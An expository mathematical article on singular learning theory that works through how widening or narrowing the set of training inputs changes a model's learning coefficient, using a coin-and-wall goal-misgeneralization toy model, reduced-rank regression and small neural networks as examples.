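# How the range of training inputs changes the learning coefficient of a learned function

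## What the learning coefficient measures and where the inputs enter

Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics that studies models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings compute the same function. In a simple example from Levine's *Math for AI safety* (2026), one column of a weight matrix is zero, so the matching row of the preceding matrix can change freely without affecting the output. Sumio Watanabe developed the theory from the late 1990s onwards, largely with tools from algebraic geometry. Its central quantity is the learning coefficient, λ, which roughly measures how precisely a model's parameters must be set for the model to compute a given function, and in that sense how complex the function is for that model.

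We compute λ from a loss, which is an average over inputs, usually the training inputs. A system in use also receives other kinds of inputs, and two functions that agree on all the training inputs may disagree on those. To infer anything from λ about a system's later behaviour, we therefore need to know which inputs the loss averages over.

### The loss and its inputs

Write the model as f(x,w), where x is an input and w is a list of d real parameters from a closed and bounded set W. The inputs come from an input distribution q(x), a probability distribution over possible inputs. This is a different thing from the rule that gives the right output for each input. For that rule, take a reference function f₀(x), the function whose outputs the loss compares with the model's. It can be the intended labels. It can also be the trained network's own outputs, if the aim is to measure the function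 that the network has in fact learned. The excess loss of a parameter setting is then

K(w) = ½ ∫ (f(x,w) − f₀(x))² q(x) dx.

The formula follows from a standard regression model in which an output y equals f(x,w) plus Gaussian noise of variance one. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) uses this model for neural networks. In the general theory, K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of the logarithm of the ratio of the data's true probability to its probability under the model. With Gaussian noise, that logarithm is ½(y − f(x,w))² − ½(y − f₀(x))². Substituting y = f₀(x) + noise and averaging over the noise leaves ½(f₀(x) − f(x,w))². Averaging this over x gives the integral.

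Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, remarks that in such a model the learner estimates the rule for the outputs, not q(x). The true distribution and the model both contain the factor q(x), so it cancels inside the logarithm and remains only as a weight on the squared differences between f and f₀. Where q(x) is zero, f and f₀ can differ by any amount without increasing the weighted total.

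Some formulas leave out q, so its role is easy to overlook. Deep linear networks, a common test case, multiply several weight matrices together with no non-linear step between them. For these networks, *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* (2024) gives K as the squared distance between the product of the matrices and a target matrix. The integral over q reduces to this distance, up to a constant factor, if the input coordinates have mean zero, variance one and no correlation with each other. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) keep the full integral over q(x) in the loss for the same networks, which is safer if the inputs are going to change.

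The support of q is the set of inputs that q can produce. It contains every input of positive probability if the inputs are discrete, and every point whose neighbourhoods all have positive probability if they are continuous. A true parameter is a parameter setting whose function matches the reference function on the whole support, and a reference function is realizable if the model has a true parameter for it. A network's own outputs are realizable because its trained parameters produce them.

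Strictly, the theory requires a little less. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) state in *The Local Learning Coefficient* that any two optimal parameters must agree almost everywhere, meaning everywhere except on a set of probability zero. Such a set adds nothing to an integral, so K(w) = 0 cannot guarantee more. For continuous functions, agreement almost everywhere implies agreement on the whole support. If f and f₀ differ at one point of the support, they differ on a neighbourhood of it, that neighbourhood has positive probability, and K is positive. Functions with jumps can still differ at isolated points. The theory places no condition on inputs outside the support. Murfet and colleagues define the true parameters as those w for which p(y|x,w) = q(y|x), without saying for which x. Because K in the same paper is an integral against q(x), K = 0 only guarantees this equality almost everywhere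 under q, though the notation could suggest that it holds for every conceivable input.

### Volume near the optimum

Fix a small tolerance ε and let V(ε) be the volume of all parameter settings with K(w) < ε. The volume shrinks as ε goes to zero. If K is real-analytic (near each point it equals a convergent power series) and true parameters exist, the volume follows the law

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

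where c is a positive constant, λ a positive rational number and m a whole number between 1 and d. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient and m is its multiplicity. Algebraic geometers know λ as the real log canonical threshold, and much of the literature uses that name or its abbreviation, RLCT.

Two examples with two parameters illustrate the exponent. For K = w₁² + w₂², the near-optimal settings fill a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ = 1. For K = w₁², with both parameters between −1 and 1, the second parameter has no effect on the loss. The near-optimal settings fill a strip of width 2√ε and length 2, with area 4ε^½, so λ = ½. At ε = 0.0001, the disc's area is about 0.0003 and the strip's is 0.04.

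Murfet and colleagues state the general rule behind both. If K looks locally like a sum of terms cᵢwᵢ² over d′ of the d directions, then λ = d′/2, half the number of directions in which a move changes the function. The factors cᵢ set how steeply the loss rises, so they affect the constant c but not the exponent. In a regular model, the kind classical statistics assumes, moving in any direction changes the function, so λ = d/2.

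Many losses cannot be written as sums of squares in any coordinates. Levine works out the example K = w₁²w₂² on the same square of parameters. The zero set consists of the two axes, and the near-optimal region around them has an area of order ε^½ · log(1/ε), which gives λ = ½ and m = 2. Lau and colleagues use K = w₁²w₂⁴, for which λ = ¼. Watanabe's review lists rules that simplify such calculations. When two losses depend on separate sets of parameters, the coefficient of their sum is the sum of their coefficients, and the coefficient of their product is the smaller of the two.

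*A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) gives an example from a very small neural network with three parameters and the loss K = (ab + c)² + a²b⁴. Substituting c′ = c + ab, a change of coordinates that preserves volume, turns the loss into c′² + a²b⁴. The first term has coefficient ½ and the second ¼, so the total is ¾, whereas a parameter count would suggest 3/2. Watanabe gets the same ¾ using resolution of singularities, a longer method that finds coordinates in which K is a product of powers and also works when no shortcut is available.

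λ can also be interpreted in bits. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, consider the information needed to specify a parameter setting to within error ε. When ε is already small, halving it requires about λ more bits, which is one bit for the disc above and half a bit for the strip.

### One solution or all of them

The global coefficient is computed from V(ε) over all near-optimal settings in W. Training ends at a single setting w\*. For that setting, Lau and colleagues introduced the local learning coefficient (LLC), an exponent defined in the same way but computed only from the settings in a small neighbourhood of w\*. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) restates a known lemma that every sufficiently small neighbourhood gives the same value.

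In the example K = w₁²w₂⁴, every point on either axis has zero loss. Near (0, 1), the factor w₂⁴ is close to 1, so the loss behaves like w₁² and the LLC is ½. Near (1, 0), the loss behaves like w₂⁴ and the LLC is ¼, as it is at the origin. The ball used to define the LLC must be sufficiently small, because a larger one can include points with a lower LLC. For example, a ball of radius 0.2 around (0, 0.1) contains the origin, so its exponent is ¼ although the LLC at its centre is ½. The global coefficient is the smallest local value among the true parameters, because the volume that shrinks most slowly eventually dominates the total.

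Both versions depend on q because both come from K. Lau and colleagues state this dependence and add that the exponent in regular models does not have it. However, they refer to the "data distribution", which in this literature usually covers both the inputs and the rule for the outputs. Murfet and colleagues, for instance, report that λ rises as the true distribution becomes more complex relative to the model, but they are referring to the rule for the outputs. Changing the inputs while keeping the rule fixed is a separate experiment.

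### Why a lower coefficient attracts more weight

The main reason to care about λ comes from Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a probability density over parameter settings, and multiplies it by the probability that each setting assigns to the n observed examples. The total over a region of parameters is the region's posterior weight before normalisation. The free energy of the region is minus the logarithm of that weight, so a lower free energy means a more favoured region. Watanabe's 2012 paper gives its behaviour for large n:

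Fₙ = nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + O(1).

Here Lₙ(w₀) is the average loss on the n examples at an optimal setting w₀, and O(1) is a random remainder that does not grow with n. Lau and colleagues show that the formula also holds for a small ball around a single w\*, with the local coefficient and multiplicity in place of the global ones.

The λ log n term follows from the volume law. After n examples, a setting with excess loss K(w) has its weight multiplied by roughly exp(−nK(w)), so settings with K far above 1/n contribute almost nothing. This leaves the volume V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ) · (log n)^(m−1), and its negative logarithm gives the second and third terms.

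Suppose two regions fit the data equally well, with coefficients ½ and 1 and multiplicity one. The first terms cancel, and the ratio of the first region's posterior weight to the second's grows like √n, so a hundred times as much data multiplies the first region's advantage by ten. At any given n, however, the remainder can still leave the second region ahead. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) criticizes the theory more generally for being inherently asymptotic.

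The comparison requires equal fit because the first term grows in proportion to n and the second only in proportion to log n. With enough data, the posterior favours a region that fits better over one that fits worse, however small the latter's λ. With less data, it can favour the worse-fitting region if that region has a smaller λ. Watanabe's review describes the posterior jumping from one neighbourhood to another as the sample grows. Fit here always means fit under q. Likewise, the theory's best-known prediction, that the expected generalization error of a Bayesian learner is about λ/n, concerns new examples from the same distribution as the training data, as Levine notes.

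The formula has other technical conditions besides K being real-analytic. The main one limits how much the log-probability ratio between the optimal and candidate parameters can vary relative to its mean. This condition holds when the reference function is realizable. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the condition is when the labels come from real data.

### Bayesian learning and gradient descent

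Engineers train large networks with stochastic gradient descent rather than exact Bayesian learning. It repeatedly adjusts the parameters by a small step to reduce the loss on a random batch of examples. Levine considers it a central open question whether this method also tends to end up at low λ. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, sees little reason to expect this a priori, but growing empirical evidence that it happens.

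Some of that evidence comes from Lau and colleagues, who trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on the CIFAR10 dataset. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and stronger momentum were each associated with a lower estimated LLC and better test accuracy, even where the training loss had fallen to zero. This is only a correlation across training settings. The true coefficients of such a network are also unknown, so the estimates are useful only for comparison.

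Larsson studies a process that follows the gradient with equal random noise in all directions, and derives a candidate limit for its motion along the set of zero loss when the gradient term is very strong. The candidate process moves towards points of lower LLC. In a heuristic version of the argument for K = w₁²w₂⁴, it starts on the axis where the LLC is ½, drifts until it hits the axis where the LLC is ¼, and stays there. The paper does not prove that the real process converges to this limit. It also assumes a real-analytic loss, which excludes networks with the common ReLU activation, and it treats the loss on a fixed sample, whereas Watanabe's theory treats the average over q.

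Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) argue in *Almost Bayesian* that, under reasonable training settings, gradient descent settles locally into a tempered (flattened or sharpened) version of the Bayesian posterior, adjusted for which regions it can reach. The volume of a low-λ region makes no difference if training never reaches it. So far, the preference for low λ has been proved only for Bayesian learners, though it is a reasonable conjecture for networks trained in the ordinary way.

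### The coin and the wall

Goal misgeneralization happens when a system keeps its skills in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one, although both goals fitted the training data. Levine retells the standard example of an agent trained to collect a coin in a video game. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to move right and kept doing so when the coin was elsewhere.

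A model with two parameters is enough to reproduce the ambiguity. Let an input describe how an episode ended. The feature x₁ is 1 if the agent reaches the coin and 0 if not, and x₂ is 1 if the agent reaches the right-hand wall and 0 if not. The model gives each ending a score,

f(x,w) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂,

and the reference function is f₀(x) = x₁, since only the coin is supposed to count. In training the coin lies against the wall, so the agent reaches both or neither. The input distribution gives positive probability to (1,1) and (0,0) and none to (1,0) or (0,1).

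The setting w = (1,0) rewards only the coin, and w = (0,1) rewards only the wall. Both give the same scores on the two training inputs, so K is zero for both and both are true parameters. Their scores differ on the inputs (1,0), where the agent gets the coin somewhere other than at the wall, and (0,1), where it reaches the wall without the coin. These are separating inputs, meaning inputs on which two functions, or two goals, give different outputs. The model is a scoring rule that leaves out how an agent moves or plans. It is small enough that one can work out its learning coefficient by hand, first for the training inputs and then for a set that includes the separating inputs.

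## Computing the coefficient on a narrow and a wider set of inputs

We can see how a change of inputs affects λ by computing λ for both sets of inputs with the same reference function. We first write out K for the inputs in the narrow support, find the true parameters, and determine λ from the shape of K around them. We then add inputs to the support and repeat these steps.

The choice of f₀ has to stay the same throughout. In the coin example, either x₁ or x₂ could serve as f₀ during training, but switching from one to the other halfway through would mean comparing two functions as well as two sets of inputs.

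With finitely many inputs, the integral in K becomes a sum. Number the inputs, write qᵢ for the probability of input i, and let dᵢ(w) be half the squared difference between f and f₀ on that input. Then

K(w) = q₁d₁(w) + q₂d₂(w) + …,

and no dᵢ is ever negative. If the noise is not Gaussian, dᵢ is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative either, so the proofs below still work.

### Solving the coin example

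In training, the input (1,1) has some probability q₁ and (0,0) has the rest. Every parameter setting gives (0,0) a score of zero, as f₀ does, so that input adds nothing to the loss and we may as well have (1,1) alone. This leaves

K(w) = ½q₁(w₁ + w₂ − 1)².

The true parameters form the line w₁ + w₂ = 1. Besides the coin setting (1,0) and the wall setting (0,1), the line also contains (½,½), which rewards both equally, and (3,−2), which rewards the coin and penalises the wall. The near-optimal settings form a strip around the line with width proportional to √ε, so λ = ½.

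Now let the separating input (1,0) occur with probability q₂. The loss becomes

K(w) = ½q₁(w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + ½q₂(w₁ − 1)².

Both terms are zero only at w = (1,0). The wall setting now has an excess loss of ½q₂ and is no longer a true parameter. Around (1,0), the near-optimal settings fill an ellipse of area 2πε/√(q₁q₂), so λ = 1.

This result does not depend on how the features are coded. If "not reached" is coded as −1 instead of 0, the separating input is (1,−1) and the second term is ½q₂(w₁ − w₂ − 1)². The only minimum is still (1,0) and λ is still 1, though the ellipse has half the area.

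Including the last possible ending, (0,1), adds a term proportional to w₂². This term is zero at (1,0), so (1,0) remains a true parameter and λ stays at 1. *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* (Kurumadani, 2024) restates a theorem of Watanabe's that λ is at most d/2, where d is the number of parameters, if the prior is positive at the true parameter. With two parameters, λ therefore cannot exceed 1.

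### Probabilities affect the constant, not the exponent

q₁ and q₂ affect the ellipse's area only through the factor that multiplies ε. More generally, if f₀ is realizable, λ depends on which qᵢ are positive but not on their size.

To prove it, let a be the smallest positive probability and b the largest, and let D(w) be the plain sum of the dᵢ over the support. Then

a·D(w) ≤ K(w) ≤ b·D(w)

for every w. Any setting with D below ε/b therefore has K below ε, and any setting with K below ε has D below ε/a. So the volume V(ε) for K lies between the volumes for D at the tolerances ε/b and ε/a. Dividing ε by a constant multiplies ε^λ by a constant, and the logarithmic factor is the same in the limit. K and D must then have the same λ and the same multiplicity m. The argument works equally well inside a small ball, so it covers the local coefficient too.

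Hirose (2023), in *Blow-up Algorithm for Sum-of-Products Polynomials and Real Log Canonical Thresholds*, states the general fact for any two functions that bound each other in this way, and considers it the most useful of the standard tools for finding λ. Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, gives a counterpart for continuous inputs when the difference is polynomial in x and the input density is positive and continuous.

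The proof uses realizability in one step, to equate K with the weighted sum of the dᵢ. K is the excess over the best achievable loss, so it equals that sum only if the sum can reach zero.

The rule applies in the limit of small ε. In the coin example, the constant 2π/√(q₁q₂) grows without bound as q₂ goes to zero, so when an input is rare, the near-optimal region can be large at any tolerance used in practice.

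### A wider support never lowers the coefficient

Adding inputs to the support gives a new plain sum D′, which contains every term of D and some new non-negative terms, so D ≤ D′. Wherever D′ is zero, D is also zero. Widening the support therefore creates no new true parameters, and it removes every old one at which some new term is positive.

In a small ball around a true parameter that remains true on the wider set of inputs, every setting with D′ < ε also has D < ε, so the volume for D′ is no larger than the volume for D. The exponent for D′ is therefore at least as large as the exponent for D. Hirose's full statement is that either λ rises, or λ stays the same and m does not rise.

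The proof has to use D rather than K because probabilities add up to one, so adding new inputs reduces the probability of old ones and can lower K at some settings. For instance, going from (1,1) alone to an even split between (1,1) and (1,0) lowers K at w = (1,1) from ½ to ¼. The rule about probabilities lets us ignore this decrease.

The global coefficient cannot fall either, since it is the smallest of the local values, and widening the inputs can only remove those values, raise them or leave them unchanged. It can rise even when the local coefficient at a particular point stays the same. For example, let f(x,w) = w₁w₂²x₁ + w₁x₂ with f₀ = 0. On the input (1,0) alone, K is ½w₁²w₂⁴, which is the example from Lau and colleagues up to a constant factor. Its local coefficient is ½ at w = (0,1) and ¼ at w = (1,0). Including the input (0,1) adds a multiple of w₁² to K, so the origin is the only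 point on the axis w₂ = 0 where K is still zero. The local coefficient at w = (0,1) is still ½, but the global coefficient has doubled from ¼ to ½.

Widening the set of inputs sometimes changes only the multiplicity. Suzuki, Ikejiri and Kurumadani (2026), in *Watanabe's Learning Coefficients in Item Response Theory*, study a model of test answers in which the chance that a respondent of ability θ gets an item right depends on a(θ − b), where b is the item's difficulty and a measures how sharply it separates strong from weak respondents. Here the respondent is the input, and there is a single item that everybody has an even chance of getting right. The model sets the first respondent's ability to zero, so with that respondent alone K behaves like a²b² near the origin, which gives λ = ½ and m = 2. A second respondent of unknown ability θ adds a²(b − θ)². The total lies between constant multiples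 of a²(b² + θ²), so by the product rule λ stays at ½ but m falls to 1, which removes the logarithmic factor from the near-optimal volume.

The widening rule is easiest to apply when f₀ is the trained network's own output function. The trained parameters then remain true parameters however far the support extends, and the local coefficient at those parameters can only stay the same or rise. If f₀ instead gives the intended labels, the model may be able to fit them on the training inputs but not on the wider set. In that case, no true parameters remain and the rule does not apply.

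### Reading off the exponent

As before, when K is comparable to a sum of squares, λ is half the number of squares. Kurumadani relates that number to derivatives. For regression with Gaussian noise, it is the number of derivatives ∂f/∂wⱼ that are linearly independent as functions on the support. In the coin example, the derivatives are x₁ and x₂. They are equal on the training inputs, so there is one square. Adding (1,0) to the support makes them linearly independent, so there are two.

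Some parameters have an effect only at second order or higher. Under conditions that Kurumadani spells out, each parameter with an independent derivative counts as one, each remaining parameter that first matters at order k counts as 1/k, and λ is half the total. Suppose the score in the coin example were w₁x₁ + w₂²x₂, still with f₀ = x₁. At w = (1,0), λ is ½ on the input (1,1) alone. Adding the input (1,0) makes K comparable to (w₁ − 1)² + w₂⁴, so the total is 1 + ½ and λ = ¾, which shows that a new input can raise λ by less than ½.

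Computer algebra can do this step for very small models. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that finds λ exactly for any polynomial in two parameters with rational coefficients, in a number of steps that grows at most quadratically with the polynomial's degree. With more parameters, we often have to settle for a bound. Kurumadani points out that the coefficient at any single true parameter is an upper bound on the global one, but finding the global value means checking every true parameter.

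A ReLU network, whose hidden units output zero whenever their input is negative, shows how the count can change in a non-linear model. Aoyagi considers a network with two hidden units that computes

max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2) + max(0, −x₁ − x₂ − 1).

If x₁ and x₂ are never negative, the second unit always outputs zero, and Aoyagi removes it and its four parameters from the calculation. Suppose there are finitely many such inputs, none exactly where a unit switches on, and three of those with x₁ + x₂ > 2 do not lie on one line. Near the given parameters, the first unit outputs a linear function on the inputs where it is active, and its three coefficients give three squares, so the local coefficient is 3/2. Adding three inputs with x₁ + x₂ < −1, again not on one line, makes the second unit active on part of the support. It contributes three more squares, so the local coefficient doubles to 3. This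 is 1 below the ceiling of 4 for eight parameters because each of the two units can be rescaled without changing the output, by multiplying its incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weight by the same number.

### Reduced-rank regression

Reduced-rank regression, a linear network with one hidden layer, is a larger example whose learning coefficient is known exactly. The function is f(x,w) = BAx, where A maps M inputs to H hidden units and B maps those to N outputs. The reference function is f₀(x) = Cx for a matrix C of rank r.

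Kurumadani (2024), in *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points*, writes K as half the average squared length of (BA − C)x and shows that the true parameters are exactly those with BA = C. The paper assumes that the input coordinates are statistically independent, but the proof only needs the inputs to span the whole space, so that only the zero matrix sends them all to zero. K then lies between two positive constant multiples of the sum of the squared entries of BA − C.

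Aoyagi and Watanabe found λ for every combination of sizes in 2005. Liu and Suzuki (2024), in *Learning under Singularity*, reprint the formula. Its main case applies when M + r ≤ N + H, N + r ≤ M + H and H + r ≤ M + N:

λ = MN/2 − (M + N − H − r)²/8, with m = 1, if M + N + H + r is even.

If that sum is odd, add ⅛ to λ and set m = 2.

A network with three inputs, three outputs and two hidden units has 12 parameters, and half of that is 6. For a target of rank 1, these three sizes and the rank sum to 9, so λ = 9/2 − 9/8 + 1/8 = 3.5. Any invertible 2×2 matrix G can be inserted between the layers, since BG⁻¹ and GA have the same product as B and A. Subtracting the four directions this makes redundant gives (12 − 4)/2 = 4, which is correct for a target of rank 2 but still too high for rank 1.

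If all inputs lie in a plane through the origin on which the target keeps rank 1, the network behaves as if it had two inputs. The sum is then 8, and λ = 3 − 4/8 = 2.5.

Both numbers can be recomputed by hand, and doing so shows where the difference comes from. Choose coordinates for the inputs and outputs so that C has a 1 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere. Let p be the top left entry of BA, u the two other entries of its first row, and v the two other entries of its first column. Near a true parameter p is close to 1, so one can use it to eliminate the first row and column, as in solving linear equations. A 2×2 block remains. BA has rank at most 2 and the elimination uses up one, so this block has rank at most 1. It is the product of a column b and a row a, with two entries each. K is therefore comparable to

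(p − 1)² + |u|² + |v|² + |a|²|b|².

These are nine coordinates, and the other three parameters have no effect on K. The first three terms contain five squares, so they contribute 5/2. In the last term, |a|² and |b|² each have learning coefficient 1, so by the product rule the term contributes 1, with multiplicity 2. The total is 3.5, which matches the formula.

For the plane, we choose coordinates in which x₃ = 0. The third column of A then multiplies only zero, and u and a have one entry each. Four squares remain and contribute ½ each, for a total of 2. In the product a²|b|², the factor a² has coefficient ½ and |b|² has coefficient 1, so the product contributes the smaller value, ½. The learning coefficient is therefore 2.5.

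Going from the plane to the whole space thus raises λ by 1. One more entry of u has to be correct, which adds ½. The other ½ comes from the product. On the plane, only one number, a, has to be zero for the product to vanish, while in the whole space two numbers have to be zero, whichever factor one chooses to set to zero.

When the inputs widen from the plane to the whole space, the local coefficient can rise by different amounts for two networks that compute the same function on the plane. On the plane, the coefficient is 2.5 where a is zero and 3 where b is zero but a is not. In the whole space, it is 3.5 at every true parameter, so the rise is 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

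The formula gives the other cases for this network:

| Inputs span | Rank of the target there | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| the whole space | 1 | 3.5 | 2 |
| a plane | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| a plane | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| a line | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| a line | 0 | 1 | 1 |

So λ depends on more than the dimension of the inputs. On a plane that C sends to zero, the function to learn is zero, and λ is 2 instead of 2.5. The formula uses the rank of C restricted to the span of the inputs, rather than its rank on the whole space.

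Inputs that fill a region of the plane x₃ = 1 are as flat as inputs with x₃ = 0, but they span the whole space, so λ is 3.5. Subtracting the mean from the data, a routine preparation step, would move them to x₃ = 0 and lower λ.

Exact values like these also help test numerical methods. For three inputs, four outputs, three hidden units and a target of rank 3, the formula gives 6, and Liu and Suzuki estimated 6.329 by sampling.

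### When no parameter setting fits the reference function

Both rules can fail without realizability, because the best parameter settings then trade off fit on some inputs against fit on others, and the balance depends on how often each input occurs.

A model with one parameter is enough to show it. Let f equal w² on each of two inputs, and let f₀ be 1 on the first and −1 on the second. No w fits both. The loss is

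½q₁(w² − 1)² + ½q₂(w² + 1)² = ½w⁴ − (q₁ − q₂)w² + ½.

If the first input is more probable, the best settings are w = ±√(q₁ − q₂), and the excess loss is quadratic around each, so λ = ½. If the second input is more probable, the best setting is w = 0, again with λ = ½. If the two are equally probable, the best setting is also w = 0, but the quadratic term cancels, leaving an excess loss of ½w⁴, so λ = ¼. λ therefore depends on the probabilities even though the support is the same in all three cases.

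The widening rule fails in the same example. On the first input alone, f₀ is realizable, the true parameters are w = ±1, and λ = ½. Adding the second input with equal probability replaces these parameters with w = 0 and lowers λ to ¼.

Worse, the theory behind λ may no longer hold. *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique* (Nagayasu and Watanabe, 2020) fits a single S-shaped curve, σ(ax + b), to a target that rises from 0 to 1, stays level and falls back to 0, with inputs uniform between −2 and 2. The curve can follow the rise or the fall but not both, and by symmetry the two choices are equally good. The numerical optima, (a,b) = (5.13, 7.71) and (−5.13, 7.71), give different functions.

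The technical condition behind the free energy formula fails when there are two different optimal functions. Nagayasu and Watanabe derive a replacement in which the expected free energy has an extra term, −μ√n with μ ≥ 0. When μ is positive, this term grows faster than λ log n, so λ no longer gives the main correction to the fit. The tie depends on the input distribution. If the left half of the interval became slightly more probable than the right, the rising curve would fit better and would be the only optimal function, even though the support had not changed.

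## Checking whether agreement on the training inputs forces agreement everywhere

Most of the examples so far had a handful of inputs, and adding one more could raise λ. But widening a continuous range of inputs often leaves λ unchanged, because if a network's output depends smoothly enough on its input, its values on a small region of inputs determine its values everywhere else. This is worth checking before comparing λ on two sets of inputs, since the two values may have to be equal.

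### Analytic continuation

Sums, products and compositions of analytic functions (those equal to a convergent power series near each point) are analytic, so a network with tanh units is analytic in its inputs as well as its parameters. The same is true of networks with swish units, x/(1 + e^(−x)), or GELU units, xΦ(x), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Both are smooth relatives of the ReLU. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) covers all three activation functions.

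Suppose two analytic functions agree on an open region, and let F be their difference. F and all its derivatives are zero throughout the region and, by continuity, on its edge. The power series of F around any point on the edge therefore has only zero coefficients, so F is zero in a ball around that point, including the part outside the region. We can extend the region of agreement past any edge in this way, so the two functions agree on the whole connected input space.

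Now suppose the support of q contains an open region and f₀ is analytic too. If K(w) = 0, the function given by w agrees with f₀ on the support. Because both functions are analytic, they then agree on every input, so no input separates two true parameters.

The scoring rule in the coin example, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, is analytic. Its weights were ambiguous only because training contained just two inputs, (1,1) and (0,0). If the features could take graded values and the training inputs filled even a tiny disc around (1,1), the coin setting (1,0) would be the only true parameter and λ would be 1 from the start.

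The condition on f₀ matters when f₀ represents the intended labels. For example, if f(x) = wx and f₀(x) = |x|, then w = 1 is a true parameter on [0,1], but there is no true parameter on [−1,1] because |x| has a corner at zero. This problem does not arise when f₀ is the network's own output and the network is analytic.

### From the same true parameters to the same λ

Continuation determines which parameters are true, but λ also depends on how fast K grows around them. Let f = w²x₁ + wx₂ and f₀ = 0. The only true parameter is w = 0, whether the training inputs are (1,0) alone or both (1,0) and (0,1). With (1,0) alone, K is proportional to w⁴ and λ = ¼. Adding (0,1) gives K a term in w², which raises λ to ½.

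The check uses the ideal generated by the differences g_x(w) = f(x,w) − f₀(x), with one difference for each input x. This ideal is the set of all finite sums in which each term is one of the differences multiplied by an analytic function of w. In the example, the difference at the input (1,0) generates the multiples of w², and the differences at the two inputs together generate the multiples of w. These two ideals are different even though both vanish only at w = 0, so an ideal contains more information than the set of points where all the differences vanish.

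Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, proves that λ depends only on the ideal when K lies between two positive multiples of a finite sum of squares f₁² + … + f_k². The reason is short. If g = h₁f₁ + … + h_kf_k, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

g² ≤ (h₁² + … + h_k²)(f₁² + … + f_k²),

and the factors hᵢ are bounded on a closed and bounded parameter set. Two lists of functions that generate the same ideal therefore have sums of squares that bound each other, and we already know that such functions have the same λ. (Lin's threshold for an ideal equals 2λ, so one has to halve it.) In a related setting, where the model's probabilities depend on its parameters through polynomials, Lin (2011), in *Algebraic Methods for Evaluating Integrals in Bayesian Statistics*, uses the name "fiber ideal".

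A continuous range of inputs gives infinitely many differences g_x, so the theorem does not apply directly. Two further steps extend it to this case. Both work near a true parameter w\* and assume that f − f₀ is analytic in x and w together.

The first step is to show that inputs outside the open region add nothing to the ideal. Expanding g_x in powers of w − w\* and dropping all terms above some degree k leaves finitely many coefficients, each an analytic function of x. Truncating every member of the ideal in the same way gives a linear subspace defined by finitely many linear equations. The coefficients of g_x satisfy these equations for every x in the open region and so, by analytic continuation, for every x in the connected input space. Hence, for every k, g_x matches some member of the ideal up to degree k. By Krull's intersection theorem, g_x is then in the ideal.

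The second step is to compare K with a finite sum of squares. Every ideal of analytic functions near a point has finitely many generators, and here we can take them to be g_x for some inputs x₁, …, x_r in the support, with none superfluous. Every other g_x is a combination of these generators with factors hᵢ(x,w), so K is a quadratic form in the generators whose coefficients are the averages of ½hᵢhⱼ over q. At w\*, hᵢ is 1 on xᵢ and 0 on the other chosen inputs, so no non-trivial linear combination of the factors vanishes on the whole support. The quadratic form is therefore positive definite at w\* and, by continuity, near it. If the support is bounded, K then lies between two positive multiples of the sum of the squared generators, which is the condition in Lin's theorem.

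Suppose two input distributions have bounded supports in the same connected input space, and each support contains an open region. If f and f₀ are analytic and f₀ is realizable, the two distributions have the same true parameters, with the same λ and m at each, and therefore the same global λ. This holds even if the supports don't overlap, for example when one is [0,1] and the other is [5,6].

Kurumadani's worked example is a network with one input, one output, four tanh units and no biases. The reference function is tanh(x), and in the chosen parameter setting one unit reproduces it while the other three have zero weights. The formula gives a local coefficient of at most 11/6, compared with 4 for half the parameter count. For networks with a single input, the formula agrees with exact values that Aoyagi found earlier. Kurumadani assumes that the inputs have positive density around zero,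 but the width of that range does not affect the formula, so the coefficient is 11/6 whether the inputs lie between −1 and 1 or between −0.001 and 0.001.

### A cubic term that the data barely constrain

It would be a mistake to conclude that a narrow range of inputs is as good as a wide one. Let f = w₁x + w₂x³, with inputs uniform on [−δ,δ], and let u₁ and u₂ be the deviations of w₁ and w₂ from their true values. The averages of x², x⁴ and x⁶ are δ²/3, δ⁴/5 and δ⁶/7, so

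K = ½[(δ²/3)u₁² + (2δ⁴/5)u₁u₂ + (δ⁶/7)u₂²].

This is zero only at u₁ = u₂ = 0, and it is comparable to u₁² + u₂², so λ = 1 for every δ. In terms of ideals, any two inputs with different non-zero magnitudes generate both u₁ and u₂. This is the regular case. Lin (2011) notes in *Singular Learning Theory* that the parameters themselves generate the ideal of a regular model.

However, an error in w₂ is easy to hide. On a short interval x³ resembles a small multiple of x, so w₁ can adjust to compensate. For a given u₂, the best adjustment is u₁ = −(3/5)δ²u₂, which leaves

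K = ½ · (4/175)δ⁶ · u₂².

The curvature that constrains w₂ is therefore (4/175)δ⁶. With noise variance 1, the posterior variance of w₂ after n examples is about 175/(4nδ⁶). We need about 44 examples at δ = 1, and about 44 million at δ = 0.1, to reduce the standard deviation to 1. Reducing it to 0.1 takes a hundred times as many in each case.

For example, when δ = 0.1, shifting the parameters by u₂ = 1 and u₁ = −0.006 changes the output by at most 0.0004 on the training interval, but by 0.994 at x = 1 and by almost 8 at x = 2. Exact agreement on the interval would force agreement at x = 2, but agreement to three decimal places barely constrains the output outside the interval.

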